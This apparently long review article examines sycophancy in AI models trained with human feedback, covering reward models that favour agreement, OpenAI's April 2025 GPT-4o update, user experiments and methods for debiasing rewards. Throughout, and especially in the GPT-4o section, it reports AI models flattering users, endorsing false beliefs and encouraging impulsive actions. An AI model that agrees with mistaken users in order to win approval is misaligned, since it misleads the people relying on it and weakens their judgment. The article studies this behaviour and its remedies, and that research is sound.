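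The team also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Best-of-N then selected fewer sycophantic answers than with the ordinary scores. The reward model evidently had some ability to recognise truthful answers that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

Training on those ordinary scores had mixed effects. Biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made two kinds of sycophancy less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

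### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often a reward model favours agreement on a given prompt. They used factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

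Answers that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, which the team calls a positive reward tilt. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?". The direction of the tilt predicted whether best-of-N would make sycophancy more or less common.

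Nevertheless, a model was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because training can't remove much sycophancy where there was little to begin with. Suppose the reward favours correction by 0.5 on 65 prompts, where the original model agrees with the user 5% of the time, and favours agreement by 0.5 on another 35, where the model agrees 30% of the time. At an optimisation pressure of 2, the rate falls from 5% to 2% on the 65 prompts and rises from 30% to 54% on the 35. Overall, sycophancy rises from 14% to 20%.

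The 30–40% figure is a rough estimate. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in confidence, warmth or length as well as in agreement, and the team didn't control for this. In 1,817 of the paper's 8,339 prompts, the user suggests the correct answer. If the figure includes these prompts, it partly reflects a preference for correct answers. Companies also use much larger reward models, which may be better at recognising errors.

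### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

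OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

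None of OpenAI's checks stopped the release. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for new models measured sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

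The new reward also changed the elicitation format. Instead of a paid annotator's choice between two answers, a thumbs-up is a verdict on a single answer from the person who wrote the prompt, usually right after reading the reply. Several of these differences could favour sycophancy:

- The user sees no second answer that might reveal an error.
- The user hasn't yet acted on the advice, so can't know how it will turn out.
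- The user may share the mistaken belief in the prompt, or may be the person the answer flatters.
- Only users who feel like clicking leave a rating, and nobody tells them what to reward.

A user's mood could also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could push many annotators' labels in the same direction, though they haven't tested this.

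Flattery swayed Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges much less when they saw one answer at a time, so that format is probably not the main problem. If people behave similarly, the more likely cause is when the rating is given or who gives it.

A small change in how much the ratings count could have been enough to reverse the reward. Suppose the main reward puts corrections 0.5 ahead of agreement, while the thumbs reward puts agreement 1 ahead. If the thumbs reward has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, agreement leads by

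$$w\times 1-(1-w)\times 0.5=1.5w-0.5.$$

Agreement becomes the better-paid answer once *w* exceeds one third. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, testing in the same format as training could inflate the result and make users' approval look like independent confirmation.

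The episode doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without each change.

### When the judge wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might reward agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder to the user or because they hold the same belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The team therefore conjectures that such "author-coupled labelling" produces more sycophantic rewards than labelling by independent annotators.

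Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time. If a share *s* of the judges hold the misconception, the agreeing answer wins with probability

$$P=0.70\,s+0.35\,(1-s).$$

When users judge answers to their own prompts, *s* is 1 and the answer that agrees with them wins 70% of the time. If independent annotators judge instead and only 20% of them hold the user's misconception, that answer wins 42% of the time, and the learned reward gap changes from 0.85 in its favour to 0.32 against it. But if 80% of the annotators hold the misconception, the agreeing answer still wins 63% of the time, so independent judges offer little protection against popular errors.

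Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. Sharma and colleagues used independent judges, expecting more reliable feedback, but did not compare them with users who held the beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets come closest to a test. In one of them, Chatbot Arena, voters judge answers to their own questions, and this dataset had by far the largest margin in favour of agreeing with invalid moral claims.

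However, Anthropic's workers also judged answers to their own requests, and their margin on those claims was only 3.4 points, so authorship alone can't explain the Chatbot Arena result. Perhaps the workers were acting as users for pay, while Chatbot Arena voters may have wanted to win a real argument. The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models, any of which could explain the gap.

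A proper test would have people ask about something they believe and choose between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them. Strangers would then judge the same pairs under the same instructions. Some of the strangers should share the belief, to separate the effect of holding it from the effect of having written the prompt. Training a reward model on each group's labels would show how much of the difference between the groups carries over to the models.

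### What users prefer and what it does to them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that put people in the user's position. The experiments had no comparison group of strangers. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read one reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that did one or the other.

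The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the sycophantic AI, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

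People gave higher ratings to the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had seen a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't change its effect on their judgment. Neither did saying that it came from a human, although people rated replies more highly when they believed this.

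These ratings resemble a thumbs-up because each person judged one kind of reply, immediately, from the user's position. The results therefore support the idea that such ratings reward sycophancy, but they don't show whether people would choose an affirming reply over a critical one if they saw both.

There was also no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compare approval with disapproval, and people may have marked down the critical replies more than they marked up the sycophantic ones. In the third experiment, no independent judge had assessed who was right. Some participants may have had good reason to think they were right, and the critical chatbot may have talked them out of it.

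The quality gap was smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a personal stake increases the preference for agreement, because a long conversation differs from a single reply in many ways.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found similar effects in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred and chose to talk to chatbots that validated their views rather than ones that challenged them. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the experiments also included an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme, made them more certain of those views, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

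### Measured levels in 2026

Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to draw out unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, they agreed inappropriately in response to between 0.18% (about six) and 47.9% of the messages. Models gave in more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34% on average) than to users who seemed open to it (14%).

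Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by seven points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. This is a problem for chatbots that remember their users. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

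These percentages describe behavior in a stress test, not in ordinary conversations. The newest models tested include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the test provides little evidence about models released later in 2026. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that levels of sycophancy can also depend on how people access a model, which makes results from different tests harder to compare.

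Automated grading can also distort measurements of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared a language model's grades in one sycophancy benchmark with those of four annotators. When the grader disagreed with most of them, it had nearly always marked a correct answer as incorrect. If that happens after a user challenges the model, the model could appear to have given in when it had kept its correct answer. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.63 on the kappa scale, and ten of the 48 responses they saw had been cut off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader did better, matching people's verdicts on about 92% of examples.

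### An artifact or a real wish?

If the preference for agreement is an artifact of how developers ask the question, it should change when they ask an equivalent question in another way. The differences between preference datasets are consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges changed only the rubric. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each, one that favoured the value and one that favoured its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team then trained a small Llama model on each rubric. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained on the rubrics that favoured the values and 36.9% in those trained on the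 opposite rubrics. It was higher with the rubric that favoured the value in all 20 cases.

That is good evidence that a rubric can produce sycophancy even when it isn't written to, though the effect was modest. The team also picked values likely to produce sycophancy, whereas among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it. Rubrics for supportiveness and its opposite set different standards, so the difference in results isn't entirely an artifact, strictly speaking. The part that comes from defining support as agreement arguably is, because a developer could ask for support without asking for agreement.

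If people really want agreement, they should prefer it across formats. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred it both when they evaluated chatbots and when they chose which one to use, and Cheng and colleagues found the same preference with different tones and sources. People also seem to enjoy validation in itself. In Rathje and colleagues' analysis, validation explained why people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots, while the one-sided selection of facts explained why their views became more extreme. A chatbot could therefore, in principle, give people much of what they enjoy without misleading them.

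But some of the preference may come from a wish for accuracy, rather than from an artifact or a wish for agreement. Someone who is 80% sure of a false belief and wants only an accurate answer should expect the answer that agrees with them to be accurate. They would choose it in any format until they learned that the belief was false. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. These people seem to have wanted honest advice and believed that they were getting it. That fits Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's finding that truthfulness is what people most often ask of AI.

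Mistakes of this kind probably explain much of the preference for false factual claims, since few people would knowingly ask for a wrong answer. Flattery and approval are different, because people can enjoy them even when they suspect they don't deserve them. People do seem to want them, but this conflicts with wanting good advice, much as lives conflicted with money in the traffic-safety problem. People may have no fixed rate for trading comfort against candour, so the format affects how much each one counts. When people rate a reply using a button under it, they do so while they still feel comforted and before the advice has had any consequences.

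GPT-4o's users may have shown such a shift. People in the A/B test liked the new model, but within two days of the full release, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. But the people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up, so this isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

A better test would have the same users rate a reply immediately and again a month later, after half of them had seen an independent assessment of the advice. If ratings of sycophantic replies fell only among those who saw the assessment, users had originally preferred those replies largely because they misjudged the quality of the advice. If ratings fell in both groups, the timing of the question mattered. If they fell in neither, developers would have to accept that some users want agreement and decide whether to provide it.

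## Attempts to remove artifacts from the reward

A developer who thinks a reward model overvalues long or agreeable answers can either subtract the effect of length or agreeableness from the reward, or collect judgments differently so that the labels are less biased. Subtraction costs less because it needs no new annotators, and researchers have tested it much more.

### Subtracting length

The simplest method is a length penalty. During training, the developer charges a fixed price κ for each unit of length ℓ:

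$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\kappa\,\ell(y).$$

Choosing κ is hard because it should equal the length bias alone, which developers can't measure directly from the data. In the earlier example, 100 extra words came with 0.4 more points, of which 0.1 was bias. If the developer subtracts all 0.4, an answer that is 100 words longer and has content worth 0.2 points more will score 0.1 below the shorter answer. Subtracting the whole slope assumes that readers value neither the extra words nor what comes with them.

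Li and colleagues compared their own method with a small fixed penalty. With the penalty, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 points below the baseline for one language model and 0.9 points above it for another. Training against a Skywork reward model without the penalty gave higher accuracy for both models, 0.5 and 1.3 points above the baseline.

They apply their own method while training the reward model. A small classifier uses the reward model's internal representation of two answers to predict which is longer, and training pushes the reward model towards representations that make this prediction harder. Accuracy rose by 3.4 and 3.6 points. But the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, only fell from 0.53 to 0.47, so it isn't clear that removing length bias produced the gain.

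The correlation of 0.53 is surprising because the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Long answers in the test may have had better content. But the labels are unlikely to have taught the model a general preference for length, so better questions for annotators might not have helped.

### Adjusting for length in evaluations

A developer can also correct the evaluation instead of the reward. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the benchmark's length-controlled version, which uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's choices from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted chances of winning over all instructions.

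Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with answers that are 150 tokens longer than the baseline's, and in the regression every 100 extra tokens add 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting the 0.30 due to length leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), this adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally moved up the ranking because they tended to write shorter answers. That fits the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

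Chatbot Arena added "style control" in August 2024. It puts differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases into the Bradley–Terry formula as extra terms, so that their effect is estimated separately from each model's score. With this control, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The regression needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model's answers are always 300 tokens longer than the baseline's, the data contain no evidence about how it would do at equal length, and the adjusted figure is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers.

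*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the adjusted figures with people's choices. GPT-4 answered the same questions under different instructions, and the table shows how often its answers beat the baseline's.

| Type of answer | People | AI judge | AI judge, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
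| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The unadjusted judge was within about five points of people's choices every time, while the adjusted one was off by 7 to 24 points. People may also have a length bias, so some of that gap could be a correction rather than an error. But concise answers probably also left out things people wanted, and the adjustment restores the wins they lost for that reason. A method can evidently rank models better on a leaderboard and still be wrong about what readers think of particular answers.

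### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply subtraction to sycophancy. Let *A*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts where the belief is false, the reward becomes

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\kappa(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \kappa(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac1\beta\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=0]}\right\}.$$

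As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and the averages are over the original model's answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correction, κ is 0.41 and the advantage disappears. When scores vary within each group, the formula gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, as training does.

Of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original did, this correction produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It only prevents an increase, so a model that endorsed a false belief 30% of the time before training may still do so that often afterwards. Calculating κ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper offers a version with a single penalty for all false beliefs, which holds agreement steady on average.

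Penalising agreement with users' false beliefs requires a program that detects agreement and a way to identify which beliefs are false. If a developer penalises agreement on every prompt, the model learns to contradict users who are right. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can endorse a belief through sympathetic framing or selective use of facts.

Suppose that, before training, 50% of a model's answers correct the user, 40% agree openly and 10% agree in a veiled way that the detector misses. Both kinds of agreement earn 0.41 more reward than a correction. Without a penalty, training at a pressure of 5 would raise agreement from 50% to 88%. With a penalty of 0.41 on open agreement, agreement would still rise to 70%, and most of it would be veiled.

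Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Li and colleagues tested their method on a fixed phrase, which is much easier to detect than tactful agreement with a mistake. They added "Yes, you are right." to an answer in 40% of the training pairs, usually the preferred one. When the phrase later appeared on the worse answer, an ordinary reward model still picked the better answer 82.6% of the time, and the corrected model did so 88.6% of the time.

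### Editing the reward model's internal signals

*One Bias After Another* examines five open reward models, four of them among the strongest available, and tries to remove their biases without retraining them.

| Bias | Test | Finding | Did the correction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad correct maths answers from 171 to 477 words on average | An older model favoured the padding; several newer ones penalised it, so short wrong answers won too often | Yes |
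| Confidence | Begin a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average | Yes |
| Position | Move the correct option within a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions | For three models |
| Agreement | The user suggests a wrong answer | Models that otherwise picked the right answer picked the user's 24% to 63% of the time | No |
| Writing style | Compare rewards with how typical a text is of a given language model | Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | No |

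The correction starts from the reward model's activations *h*, the list of numbers from which it computes the reward. For length, the researchers average the activations for padded answers and for concise answers to the same questions. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction *p*. They then remove the part of every new answer's activations that lies along *p*:

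$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With α = 1, all of it goes. If the reward is a weighted sum of the activations, *w*ᵀ*h*, the new reward is

$$r'=r-\alpha\,(w^{\top}p)\,(p^{\top}h).$$

This method still subtracts a term from the reward, but bases it on an internal measure of padding, *p*ᵀ*h*, instead of the word count. The reward model's own weights determine the amount subtracted per unit of padding, which can be negative. A model that penalises padding therefore scores long answers higher after the correction, as the newer models did.

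Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, going from 70.1% before the length correction to 69.3% after. In a best-of-64 test, the typical correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five reward models. On school maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gains are small, but the method needs little data and doesn't seem to do much harm.

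Removing an artifact from the reward can also remove useful signal. In another test, the researchers checked whether reward models preferred the label "high confidence" on questions they could answer and "low" on those they couldn't. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose preference for confidence had partly reflected which questions it could answer. Removing only half the signal left the second model's calibration intact.

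Agreement is harder to remove because the useful and harmful kinds seem to share the same internal signal. Any edit that weakened the reward models' preference for responses that agree with mistaken users also weakened their preference for responses that agree with users who were right, or had some other drawback.

### Trading one bias for another

A correction can also work on its target and do damage elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The covariance formula from the discussion of training shows how it happens. Under weak pressure, training changes the average of any feature *g* by about β Cov(*g*, *r*), so subtracting κℓ from the reward changes that average by a further

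$$-\beta\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,\ell).$$

If the original model's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and a length penalty makes the trained model's answers sound more confident. The same penalty makes them less accurate if the original model's longer answers tend to be more accurate.

To test this, the team trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

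| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change during training, so the penalty must have caused the decline. The team's explanation is that a model under pressure to be brief drops phrases such as "I'm not sure" because they use tokens and lower the score.

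That explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers leave the model less room to work through a problem, which may have lowered its accuracy even if no pressure moved to confidence. Prompting the original model to write 170-token answers would help distinguish the two explanations. The result is bad for a developer either way, and one who checked only length would have concluded that the change had worked.

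Length control doesn't always do this much harm. The length-controlled Qwen3 models described earlier scored no worse on chat benchmarks, though those benchmarks weren't designed to detect misplaced confidence.

The team also checked whether length was linked to sycophancy in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy in such conversations, although it didn't in the training experiment.

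### Why ordinary tests miss the swap

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the covariances in the formula depend on the answers that the language model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces one bias with another or lowers quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses the same reward model, correction and test set with four language models. The test results are identical, but training leads to different outcomes because length, confidence and quality are correlated differently in each model's answers.

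The proof relies on test answers from a source other than the model being trained. If the answers come from that model, a developer can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, as long as training doesn't lead to answers the model rarely gave before training.

Testing a length correction across prompts can hide bias among answers to the same prompt. One published method estimates the average reward at each length with a smooth curve and subtracts that curve from the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N chooses among answers to one prompt, and there the method overcorrected. The four newer models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter answers before. On maths problems,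 all five favoured longer answers. Length-controlled win rates got worse for two reward models and better for two others, and one model's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

The team recommends testing a correction by training or running best-of-N with at least two different language models, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had all this evidence. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, and another twelve improved quality but were published without enough information about other biases. The recommendation is sound but demanding, because it requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers mostly lack for the tasks where they need a reward model. It also can't rule out a shift to some feature that nobody measured.

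Correcting several biases together may help. When Li and colleagues corrected a reward model for length and the flattering phrase at once, it did better on both than an ordinary model, and its overall RM-Bench accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.0%. But it did worse on each bias than a model corrected for that bias alone.

### Changing how annotators give judgments

Removing biased labels can be worthwhile even when they are rare. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which 0.7% of the pairs falsely favoured bold text and 1.4% falsely favoured lists. The model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Without those pairs, the rates were 49% and 52.5%. Accuracy on four parts of RewardBench also fell by four to eight points, which is hard to explain by the loss of about 2% of the data.

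In that experiment, the researchers knew which labels were false because they had made them. In real projects, researchers have to find the bias first or collect judgments in a way that prevents it.

| Change | What it can reveal | Main cost | Evidence of a better reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items | Random or careless answers | 5–10% on top of the labelling budget | Open |
| Reword some items | Answers that depend on wording | 15–25%, including the work of writing the pairs | Open |
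| Allow ties or "unsure" | Missing or very weak preferences | Fewer labels that name a winner | Open |
| Collect scores and comparisons | Answers that depend on the response mode | A second judgment of each answer | A gain of about one point on RewardBench |
| Use independent judges | Bias from judging answers to one's own prompt | Another person to read each conversation | A conjecture only |
| Audit the annotators' state | Drift with stress or exposure to disturbing content | Records of working conditions | No results yet |

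The percentages come from Ghafouri and colleagues, who do not establish whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency improves a reward model. The 3.2-point gain in the Skywork experiment was larger than any in the table, but it probably came from correcting factual mistakes rather than removing artifacts.

Repeated items are easy to add, but each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 of them for a reliable estimate. At a repetition rate of 5%, someone who labels 200 items would see only ten. Developers also can't replace repeated items by screening people in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in the team's data. The larger limitation is that repetition detects only random errors and misses any bias that all annotators share.

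Rewording a question can detect a bias that annotators share. Half of them might see "Is this response helpful?" and the other half "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If their average judgments differ, the wording is responsible. The test needs no additional labels, but someone has to write the pairs of questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 1,000 pairs would take two to four hours of skilled work. That is less than 15 seconds each, which seems optimistic because both versions must ask the same question, and a change such as "accurate" to "accurate and complete" alters it.

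The benefit of allowing ties depends on what the developer does with them. Suppose annotators who must choose between two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time, which produces a reward gap of 0.41. When they can call a tie, half of them do, and the rest still favor the longer answer 60–40. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, the longer answer gets 55% and the gap falls to 0.20. If the developer discards the ties, the gap stays at 0.41. Many pipelines discard them because the standard loss requires a winner.

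Collecting both scores and comparisons is the only change in the table with a measured gain, but nobody in that project tested whether the combined reward model had less bias. With both formats, the developer could also estimate how much more length counts in one than in the other and subtract that difference.

Independent judges would reduce the effect of users' own beliefs on the labels, but they might know less about what the users needed. A project could have them judge a sample of conversations that users had already rated, and compare the two sets of labels before paying for a full second set.

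### Auditing the annotators' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether difficult working conditions change what annotators reward. They hypothesise that people under prolonged strain prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. In one example, strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises the chance of choosing such an answer from 50% to 65%. The overall share of labels favouring comforting answers then rises to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. At an optimisation pressure of 10, a model that originally wrote comforting answers half the time would write them 77% of the time.

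This bias would be hard to measure precisely. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, a correlation of only 0.1 within groups makes them about as informative as 48 independent people. Test labels from the same workforce would also hide the bias.

The proposed pilot study would examine the output of language models instead of the annotators. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training, and measure how soon each answer validates the user's feelings and how much it redirects the user to practical help. It would then test whether such comfort is concentrated in answers about grief or loneliness, as the hypothesis predicts, or is equally common on all topics.

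Even a clear result wouldn't show that strain was the cause. GPT-4o, not human annotators, rated the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3, so at most the study could detect a pattern passed from one model to another. A company with timestamps and annotator IDs could test the hypothesis more directly by checking whether each annotator's choices drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts while the topic and instructions stay the same.
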